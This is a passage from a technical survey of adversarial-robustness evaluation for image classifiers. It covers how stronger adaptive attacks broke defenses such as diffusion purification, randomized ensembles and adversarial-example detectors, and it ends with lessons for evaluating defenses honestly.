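An attack often needs other changes besides averaging over a defense's randomness. For example, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines predictions from several layers and several noisy resolutions, and randomly shifts the image's position, contrast and color. Its rule for combining the layers, CrossMax, takes the third-highest adjusted score for each class.

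Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained networks with the released code and measured 61.8% against AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. They then built a stronger attack within the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, starting from PGD:

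| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more draws, further steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps averaged out more of the noise. When the evaluators fixed the random draws, the spikes in the loss mostly disappeared, so randomness had caused most of them.

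The largest drop in accuracy came from attacking a copy of the defense that replaces CrossMax with a plain average. Under CrossMax, the score for a class depends on whichever layer currently ranks third, and a small change to the image can put a different layer there. An average changes smoothly with the scores from all the layers. Many images that fooled the copy also fooled the original, which should not have happened if CrossMax had made the defense robust.

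EOT then reduced accuracy by only five points, but this understates its value because the last row also reflects an increase to as many as 100 draws per step. A separate test showed that too few draws made the attack much weaker. Using more than 100 draws gave no consistent gain. For the last row, the evaluators also replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class.

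The defense's readable gradients had helped make it look convincing, but such gradients do not guarantee robustness. An attack without a distance limit produced recognizable pictures of the target class, even from a blank image. Many robust networks share this property, so it suggested that the defense relied on features people recognize. ME-Net, an earlier defense, also had readable gradients and low robustness. An attack without a limit can follow the overall trend of the loss over large distances, while spikes in the loss close to the image can hinder an attack within 8/255. Some of the small changes that broke the defense were also readable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog.

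The first published break had a bug. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr ran their attack in several stages, and at each stage the code measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the final changes were up to ten times that limit. Fort, the defense's designer, found the error. In the corrected evaluation, one script ran the attack and saved the finished images to disk, and a separate script tested them against the original defense and data.

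The corrected version also includes an attack that Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had developed independently. It starts with changes up to three times the permitted size and gradually shrinks them to the limit. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%, so the low figure does not depend on one team's code. Using the better of the two attacks for each image reduced accuracy to 10.9%.

### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

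A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often over 1,000 steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used the last part of this process as a defense, which they called DiffPure. It has three steps:

1. **Add noise.** The defense shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, giving $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$.
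2. **Denoise.** The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, about 100 for CIFAR-10, and adds a little fresh noise as it goes.
3. **Classify.** An ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining, labels the result.

With a common noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.90 after 100 of 1,000 steps. Diffusion models normally scale pixel values to between −1 and 1. On that scale, the noise at this step has a standard deviation of 0.32, while an attacker limited to 8/255 can change each value by at most 0.06. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of clean ones, so the model should be more likely to recover a clean image. But too much noise erases the object in the picture.

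However, the noise does not remove the attacker's change, and all parts of that change shift the score in the same direction. For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, noise of this size typically shifts the score by about 0.09, while the attack shifts it by 0.96. DiffPure's robustness therefore depends on what the denoising network does with the attacker's change.

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255 and 20 draws per gradient. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture, without extra training data, reached 65.24%. DiffPure also seemed to resist kinds of attack it was not designed for.

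### DiffPure under better attacks

Computing an exact gradient in the usual way requires keeping the intermediate results of every denoising step in memory, and evaluators didn't have enough memory for this. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs those results by solving a second equation backwards in time. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but in practice the solver's numerical errors can make it inaccurate.

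BPDA, which treats the cleaning step as if it returned its input unchanged, was no more effective, leaving DiffPure with 81.40% accuracy. The approximation needs the cleaned image to stay close to the input, but Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that it does not. The average ℓ2 distance between adversarial images and their clean originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after.

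Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the denoising process with fewer, larger steps so that they could compute the gradient through it without running out of memory. Using this gradient, PGD with EOT at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for the same attack using adjoint gradients. AutoAttack reduced it to 63.60%. They therefore recommended PGD with EOT for testing these defenses.

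Under a smaller ℓ2 limit of 0.5, Lee and Kim still measured 79.45%, so they did not refute DiffPure's claim of 78.58% at that limit. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

Later attacks used exact gradients. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, were the first to apply a memory-saving method, gradient checkpointing, to these defenses. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step, then works backwards, repeating one step at a time and applying the chain rule:

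$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with $t$ denoising steps left. Only the memory for the stored images, which are small, still grows with the number of steps, but the computer has to run each step twice.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, measured 45.83% accuracy under attack using exact gradients with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws. Doubling the draws (45.64%) or the steps (46.16%) barely changed this. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, got almost the same result with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. They also tested a variant of the defense that averages the outputs from 50 purifications of each image. It raised accuracy on clean images from 89.00% to 93.33% but slightly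 lowered accuracy under attack.

The table gives the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, with 20 draws per gradient:

| Year | Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| 2023 | PGD | Through fewer denoising steps | 46.84% |
| 2024 | PGD | Exact | 45.83% |
| 2026 | APGD, one purification | Exact | 45.69% |
| 2026 | APGD, 50 purifications averaged | Exact | 42.75% |

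The last four figures differ by little more than the sampling error, and all are well below the 65.24% achieved by the adversarially trained network that DiffPure had appeared to beat.

Kang and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 46.88%, but it is less reliable. Du and colleagues ran the DiffAttack code, tested the resulting images over 50 purifications, and measured 61.57%. They warn that an evaluator who stops at the first random purification that leads to a misclassification will overstate the attack's success. Kang and colleagues had also expected gradients to vanish over so many steps, so they added a second loss that pushes the intermediate images off course. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found that this and similar additions weakened the attack, and that accurate gradients worked better alone. The length of the computation therefore does not seem to have been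 the main obstacle.

Kassis and colleagues also found errors in every earlier implementation of checkpointing for these defenses. In some, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others did not reproduce the same random noise on both passes. The most serious omission was in attacks on newer purifiers, which start from pure noise, so that the input affects the output only by guiding the denoising. Earlier attacks ignored the gradient through this guidance.

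### Repeated attempts and known random numbers

A random defense may classify an image correctly once and wrongly the next time, so its measured accuracy depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a defense misclassifies an image on 20% of draws, an attacker who submits it ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that tests with a single attempt underestimate this risk. The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the system, since a login system can block someone after a few failures, while a spammer can keep sending the same picture.

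Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to the wrong label. By that measure, attacks with corrected gradients reduced the accuracy of diffusion purification to below 17.19%. This is consistent with the figures of about 45%, which come from tests that gave the attacker one attempt.

A test in which the attacker knows the random numbers gives a similar result. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced it to separate the effect of randomness from that of purification. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8%, and that of a version with less randomness fell to 4.98%. A white-box attacker normally does not know these numbers, so the test goes beyond DiffPure's threat model. Knowing them lets the attacker tailor the change in the input to each draw, instead of having to find one change that works for most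 draws. DiffPure's accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know them may therefore be well above 17%. The best attacks so far show only that it is no higher than about 43% to 46%.

Some of DiffPure's robustness is real. Liu and Wei fixed the random draws and purified slightly different versions of the same image. The versions were about 1.0 from their center in ℓ2 distance before purification and 0.24 after it. Purification therefore shrinks the attacker's change to about a quarter of its size, even though it moves the whole group of images away from the original. When the draws vary, they cause about 170 times as much variance in the result as the attacker does.

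Researchers disagree about how to count the protection from randomness. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking that expectation over transformation (EOT) fails to remove. Wang, Fu and colleagues also criticize EOT, because averaging can combine gradients that point in different directions, and their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. But if no single change to the input can fool the model on most random draws, some of the protection is real against an attacker with one attempt.

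Better attacks have shown that randomness matters less than it first appeared. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a version with deterministic denoising had 39.86% accuracy, 31 points below the random version. When Li and colleagues compared similar versions under their stronger attack, the gap was less than five points.

### Attacks outside the ℓ∞ limit

To make diffusion purification more reliable, Kassis and colleagues proposed purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote on the label. This kept some robustness against attacks with an ordinary distance limit. The same researchers then broke both this defense and the standard version using low-frequency changes, which alter neighboring pixels together to form broad, smooth patterns. Accuracy fell to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Smooth patterns resemble the content of natural photographs, so the denoising network has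 difficulty removing them.

That result does not refute DiffPure's claim for changes of up to 8/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the attack does not limit ℓ∞ distance, so individual pixels can change by more than 8/255. It instead limits LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that compares the features a neural network extracts from two images.

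The attack does count against DiffPure's broader claim to protect against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Nie and colleagues had supported that claim with tests on ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes and small spatial distortions, none of which resembled the low-frequency patterns.

### The purifiers of 2026

Researchers still propose new purifiers, and many now test them with stronger attacks. *NADD* (2026) used PGD with 20 draws per gradient on 512 images, and noted that the adjoint method can overstate robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) used exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 draws.

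*PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a purifier without randomness, so attacks on it do not need EOT. It reports 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 200-step ℓ∞ attack. But that attack used BPDA, under which DiffPure had kept more than 80% accuracy, compared with about 46% under exact gradients. The PurSAMERE result would be stronger evidence of robustness if it held under an attack that computes the gradient through the purifier.

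*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports much higher accuracy. Its purifier repeatedly moves the image toward a combination of versions denoised at different noise levels. One variant kept 88.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255, compared with 93.45% on clean images. The attack used 20 steps and replaced the gradient through the whole purification process with a one-step approximation.

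They then ran AutoAttack with EOT through the full process on 128 images. The accuracy of the simplest version fell from 88.27% to 71.09%, so the earlier, less compute-intensive attack had missed many adversarial examples. A version that also uses a learned model of adversarial changes kept 87.50% accuracy. Its accuracy was 90.10% under the low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure to 0%, though that test used only 64 images in each of three trials. These results are better than DiffPure's, but DiffPure's original 70.64% also came from an attack that its designers considered strong, and later attacks lowered that figure by about 25 points.

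Purifiers also share weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues created adversarial images using one diffusion purifier and tested them on other purifiers, including simple filters and image compression. With an ℓ∞ limit of only 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the systems used the same classifier after the purifier, which may have helped the attacks transfer. Still, a designer who keeps the choice of purifier secret, or switches between several at random, cannot assume that an attack on one will fail against the rest.

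## Detectors, and attacks that pursue the wrong objective

A detector gives a classifier one more possible output, "reject", for inputs that look tampered with. Many designers turned to detectors after attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly failed, because noticing an altered image seemed easier than recovering its true label.

A detector is robust for an image $x$ with label $y$ if

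$$C(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x): \; C(x') \in \{y, \text{reject}\}$$

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. Papers usually report a detection rate, the share of adversarial examples that the detector rejects, and a false positive rate, the share of ordinary images that it rejects by mistake. The attacker must cause a wrong label and also avoid rejection. Several detectors have looked strong only because the attacks used to test them tried to cause a wrong label but didn't try to avoid rejection.

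### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used their own ℓ2 attack and considered three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the bare classifier, unaware that there is a detector. This is a static attack.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its weights, and designs the attack around them.
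- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and how its designers trained it, but has to train a substitute on other data.

Even the zero-knowledge attacker did better than expected against six of the ten detectors. One detector, a small network that took the classifier's inner-layer activations as input, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

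Another detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from most to least variation across the training images. Adversarial MNIST digits had unusually large weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image border, where nearly every genuine digit has pixels of exactly zero and the attack had left small positive values. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. The detector relied on an artifact of existing attacks on MNIST, which an attacker can avoid by leaving the border unchanged.

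For the perfect-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function. Suppose the classifier has $N$ classes and the detector outputs a number $D(x)$ that is positive when it considers the image adversarial. They defined

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & i \le N \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

If the highest ordinary logit is 8, the extra class scores 12 when $D(x)$ is 0.5, so $G$ chooses it, but only 4 when $D(x)$ is −0.5, so $G$ chooses an ordinary class. This construction requires the highest ordinary logit to be positive. The attacker treats $G$ as a classifier with $N+1$ classes and runs the usual attack on it. An image that $G$ assigns to the target class both fools the original classifier and passes the detector.

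This attack always succeeded against a separate detection network that had caught 98% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST. A similar detector, which gave the classifier an eleventh class for adversarial examples, did no better. The table gives the average ℓ2 change that the perfect-knowledge attacker needed on MNIST:

| Detector | ℓ2 change |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Blurring the image before classification | 2.05 |
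| Extra class for adversarial examples | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | 2.31 |
| Disagreement between randomized copies (dropout) | 3.68 |
| Distance from training images in the last hidden layer | 3.81 |

The last detector in the table was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical of their new class than the original images did of their own. Blurring failed because averaging neighboring pixels is equivalent to adding a layer to the network, and the attacker can differentiate through that layer. A statistical test that compares whole sets of images could not distinguish 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from genuine ones.

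Dropout was the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner considered not completely broken. It runs the network about 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first built a merged function as before, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. No constant could balance the measure of disagreement against the size of the change, because the measure came from probabilities, which vary by orders of magnitude. They then dropped the detector from the formula and looked for a change that made several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, all predict the target class. When the copies agree, the detector also finds little disagreement, and 98% of these attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 the change had to be about five times larger than without the detector, though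 people still could not see it.

Keeping the detector's weights secret gave little protection. Against the extra-class detector, a limited-knowledge attacker who trained a substitute model on half of the data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

### "The Odds are Odd"

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, based a detector on how logits respond to noise. They argued that common attacks find fragile changes that fit one exact image. Such an adversarial example is surrounded by images that the network would still assign to the original class, so random noise tends to push its logits back toward that class. Noise does not push a genuine image's logits in any particular direction.

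The test adds noise $\delta$ to the input many times and compares the predicted class $y$ with every other class $i$. Tramèr and colleagues, who included this detector in their study of thirteen defenses, split its statistic into two parts:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits. The quantity $s_2$ is the lead of the predicted class without noise, and $s_1$ is minus its average lead with noise. Their sum is the lead that noise destroys. The detector rejects an image if the sum exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. Some invented figures show how two familiar attacks fail against a threshold of 3:

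| Image | Lead without noise | Lead with noise | Lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Minimum-distance attack | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the prediction is abnormally confident and $s_2$ is too large. Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack stops just past the decision boundary. The wrong class leads only slightly there, and noise easily carries the image back across, so $s_1$ is too large. To pass the detector, an adversarial example must be classified with about as much confidence as a genuine photograph and be about as resistant to noise.

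Roth and colleagues reported that the test caught 99.1% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. They also tried an attacker who knew the defense and ran PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, a method they took from the attack on the dropout detector. Detection fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives, and they concluded that even this attacker could not evade the defense.

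The borrowed recipe solves only half of the problem. Averaging over noise makes the new label more stable, which lowers $s_1$, but the attack still pushes confidence as high as it can, so $s_2$ remains abnormal. Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal instead. They picked a genuine image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimize

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack, called logit matching, gives every logit a target value, so the search is not driven to make the prediction more confident than that of a real photograph. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A slower version of the detector, which combined ten sources of noise, caught 10%. Tramèr and colleagues then used EOT to average the logit-matching loss over the noise, and detection fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector rejected genuine images.

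Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently broke the test with almost the same idea. They made the logits of adversarial examples match the average logits of genuine images in the target class, both with and without noise, and detection fell to 2.2% or less at a false positive rate of 5%. They also trained a neural network to detect the new adversarial examples from the same logits. It caught 62.7% of them, but an attack aimed at that network cut the rate to 1.7%. After repeated retraining against fresh attacks, the detector caught 2.9%, fewer than it would have caught by rejecting 5% of images at random.

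An attacker can also make the output of an inner layer match that of a genuine image. This method, called feature matching, works against many detectors. A detector that reads later layers then receives nearly the same numbers as it would from the genuine image. Matching is harder on adversarially trained networks, where small changes to the input affect the logits less. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the noise test would work on such a network.

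### When a higher loss is not a stronger attack

The attacks that failed against the noise test failed because they pursued the wrong objective, not because their gradients were bad. PGD raised its loss as intended, but a higher loss did not bring the input closer to passing the detector. Roth and colleagues found that the detection rate hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps. More steps cannot fix a wrong objective, so a stable detection rate can be mistaken for robustness.

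Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if, whenever one altered image fools the defense, every image with a higher loss fools it too. With an inconsistent loss, even a search that finds the highest possible value may return an image that the defense handles correctly.

Cross-entropy is a slightly inconsistent attack objective even for an ordinary classifier, because a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. With three classes, probabilities of 45% for the correct class and 27.5% for each of the others give a loss of 0.80 and a correct label. Probabilities of 48%, 52% and 0% give a lower loss, 0.73, and a wrong label. This is a minor problem, because a high enough loss guarantees that some other class is more probable than the correct one. With a detector, there may be no loss that guarantees a successful attack, because a very high loss can itself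 cause the detector to reject the input.

### Dummy classes

The same fault reappeared in DUCAT, a defense based on adversarial training that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. They had noticed that up to 40% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images defeated networks trained by several different methods, and suspected that requiring the same label for an image and its adversarial version was too strict. DUCAT adds a dummy class for each real class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. The training label for a clean image of a cat puts 75% of the weight on "cat" and 25% on "dummy cat", while the label for an adversarial image of a cat puts all of it on "dummy cat". At run time, a separate step converts "dummy cat" back to "cat". The dummy classes thus serve as a detector that corrects the label instead of rejecting the image.

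Wang and colleagues knew that the idea could overfit to one attack, because an earlier version with no overlap between the labels had done well under PGD but failed under AutoAttack. The final version passed AutoAttack. Added to ordinary adversarial training with PGD, it raised accuracy on clean images from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 from 46.74% to 58.61%.

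But AutoAttack looks for an image on which any other output beats the correct one:

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

The easiest way to achieve this is usually to raise the dummy twin, which the network has learned to favor for adversarial images. The attack counts that as success, and the system then converts the dummy label back to the right answer. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, give the condition that a real success must meet with $K$ classes, where class $y$ has its twin at position $y+K$:

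$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose "cat" has a logit of 6, "dummy cat" 2 and "dog" 3, and a standard attack changes these to 4, 7 and 3.5. The attack aims to raise any other logit above "cat", and the highest of them has gone from 3 points below it to 3 points above. But "dummy cat" also counts as a cat, so the image is misclassified only if "dog" exceeds both cat logits. "Dog" was 3 points below the higher of the two and is now 3.5 below, so the attack has made the image harder to misclassify.

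Yu and colleagues' attack lowers both the correct class and its twin, and puts more weight on whichever is currently ahead. It overtook AutoAttack's final result within 3 steps, while AutoAttack uses about 4,900. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three kinds of adversarial training, first without dummy classes and then with them:

| Training method | Without dummies, AutoAttack | With dummies, AutoAttack | With dummies, new attack |
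|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

A chart in the same paper shows 26.42% instead of 29.52% for the new attack's first result, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, in every row, the dummy classes appear to have made the network less robust than the same training without them. The comparison uses two different attacks, but dummy classes can't mislead AutoAttack on a network that has none.

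### From a detector to a classifier

Each new detector needs its own attack, but its claimed robustness can be judged before anyone builds that attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

The classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have moved up to $\varepsilon/2$ from the original $x$, and runs the detector on it. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns that label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label the detector gives that image.

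The answer is always right if the detector is robust for $x$. The search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and a robust detector accepts it. The search also cannot return a wrong label. Any image $x'$ that it finds satisfies

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

and within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ the detector either rejects or gives the correct label. Error-correcting codes follow the same logic, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

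Conversely, a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labeled image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. Suppose this detector accepted an image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and gave it a wrong label. The point halfway between the two would lie within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. It would need the wrong label because the detector accepted the image, and the right label because the classifier is robust around $x$, which is a contradiction. The detector is less accurate on ordinary images because it also rejects those close to a decision boundary.

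Neither construction is practical. Searching every image within $\varepsilon/2$ is intractable for a deep network, and gradient descent may miss the one accepted image. But the search needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the difficulty is generalizing to new images. If he is right, a strong detection claim should be as surprising as the classification claim it implies.

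He applied this to 14 published detectors. One, by Miller and colleagues, implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That would yield a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes of up to 1.45, while the best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that size. A detector for MNIST was reported to withstand ℓ2 changes of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and most had tested only fixed attacks.

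"The Odds are Odd" was one of the two that passed. Its reported figures implied about 66% accuracy at 4/255, which was plausible because the best classifier reached 79%. However, logit matching had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The reduction can therefore expose implausible claims, but passing it does not show that a claim is true.

Detection can still be useful under Tramèr's result, because a detector may cover twice the distance at the same accuracy. The best proven results fit this closely, with one certified classifier reaching 39% accuracy at 4/255 and a certified detector reaching 37% at 8/255. Tramèr leaves open whether an efficient conversion exists and whether extra computation at run time could produce more robust classifiers. His proof also requires a true distance, so it doesn't cover stickers and other patches, whose usual measure of size violates the inequality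 above.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the intractable search by bounding how fast the network's outputs can change. A small perturbation that crosses a decision boundary cannot carry the image far beyond it, so the detector rejects images whose top two class scores are too close. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it rejected every adversarial example tested within the stated limit, but a proof covered only 62% to 82% of them because the bound was an estimate. Many clean images also lie near a boundary, and at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of all clean images. Adversarial training of the underlying classifier cut that to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

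## How an adaptive evaluation is done, and why authors' own tests fall short

"The Odds are Odd" tested its own detector with attacks that used full knowledge of how it worked, but missed the attack that reduced its detection rate to zero. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no designers ran adaptive attacks on their own defenses in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet the same researchers circumvented every one of the thirteen recent defenses they re-examined.

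### Thirteen defenses

They chose defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and kept only one when several shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. They reported on every defense they first selected, so they did not get thirteen out of thirteen by leaving out the ones that held. But because they picked the defenses by hand, the result can't be used as a failure rate for defenses in general. "Nearly all" slightly overstates how many papers included an adaptive test, since their case notes describe three of the thirteen as having no explicit one.

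The table shows six of the defenses on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ limit is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Idea | Accuracy, earlier attack | Accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to place each class near a fixed point | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many networks that each answer a yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
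| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Averages predictions over blends with other images | about 57% | 44% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

The last three defenses kept a fair amount of accuracy, but it came from adversarial training. The network used in mixup inference already had 42.5% accuracy without the blending. ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training both ended up less accurate than ordinary adversarial training.

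Tramèr's team needed no new techniques. They used PGD, BPDA, averaging over random draws and feature matching, all of which the defenses' designers could have used too. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

Six themes recur in the attacks:

- Attack the whole defense, including any preprocessing.
- Find the components that matter most and target those.
- Change the objective if that makes the attack simpler, for example by aiming at one wrong class at a time.
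- Use a consistent loss, so that a higher value always means a stronger attack.
- Try several ways of optimizing the loss.
- If the defense includes adversarial training, train it against a strong adaptive attack.

Above all, they tried to keep each attack simple, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. They did not treat the themes as rules. For example, the defense EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which use low-precision arithmetic. The new attack targeted the average of the networks' probabilities, which is not a consistent loss for a majority vote. It still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, while the designers had reported 13.5% at a perturbation limit three times as large.

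### Why designers miss the attack

Designers often reuse an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The ME-Net paper used BPDA because it had broken similar preprocessors, but computed each gradient from a single random deletion of pixels. Averaging over 40 deletions reduced the accuracy of the version without adversarial training from 35% to 15%. The mixup inference paper averaged too late, combining the finished images from several PGD runs that had each already failed. A new attack instead included the defense's blending of images in the gradient at every step.

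Some attacks stop too early. The designers of ensemble diversity tested it with a long list of attacks, but several were close variants of PGD and ran for only 10 steps. Their results included a warning sign, because at one limit the defense beat a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% to 27.8%) and the paper did not comment on it. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' own code and changed one thing at a time:

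| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

One alternative to PGD starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards it. PGD starts near the original and moves outward, so the two attacks tend to get stuck on different images.

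Complicated losses cause trouble too. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" is a detector with two tests. It rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. Its designers attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, and the term for fooling the classifier probably drowned out the other three. The replacement attack needs no combined loss. It first makes a confident adversarial example $x'$, then looks along the line

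$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

for a point that passes both tests. If the point is robust to noise but too far from the boundary, a binary search lowers $\alpha$, and if it is too close to the boundary, the search raises it. This brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

The original evaluation also left out the sign operation in PGD. When a classifier is very confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can be as small as $10^{-5}$, so without the sign the attack hardly moves. At one perturbation limit, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 32% with a loss based on logits. Tramèr's team read the code because this gap was much larger than usual.

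An adaptive attack can fail even when its loss function is nearly right. One defense for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. The designers tested it with such an attack, which did not always succeed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. Tramèr's team wrote their own version, which always succeeded. It needed a median change of 46 units on a 65,536-unit scale, compared with 41 for an undefended system. They could not find out what had gone wrong in the original because the designers had not released their attack code.

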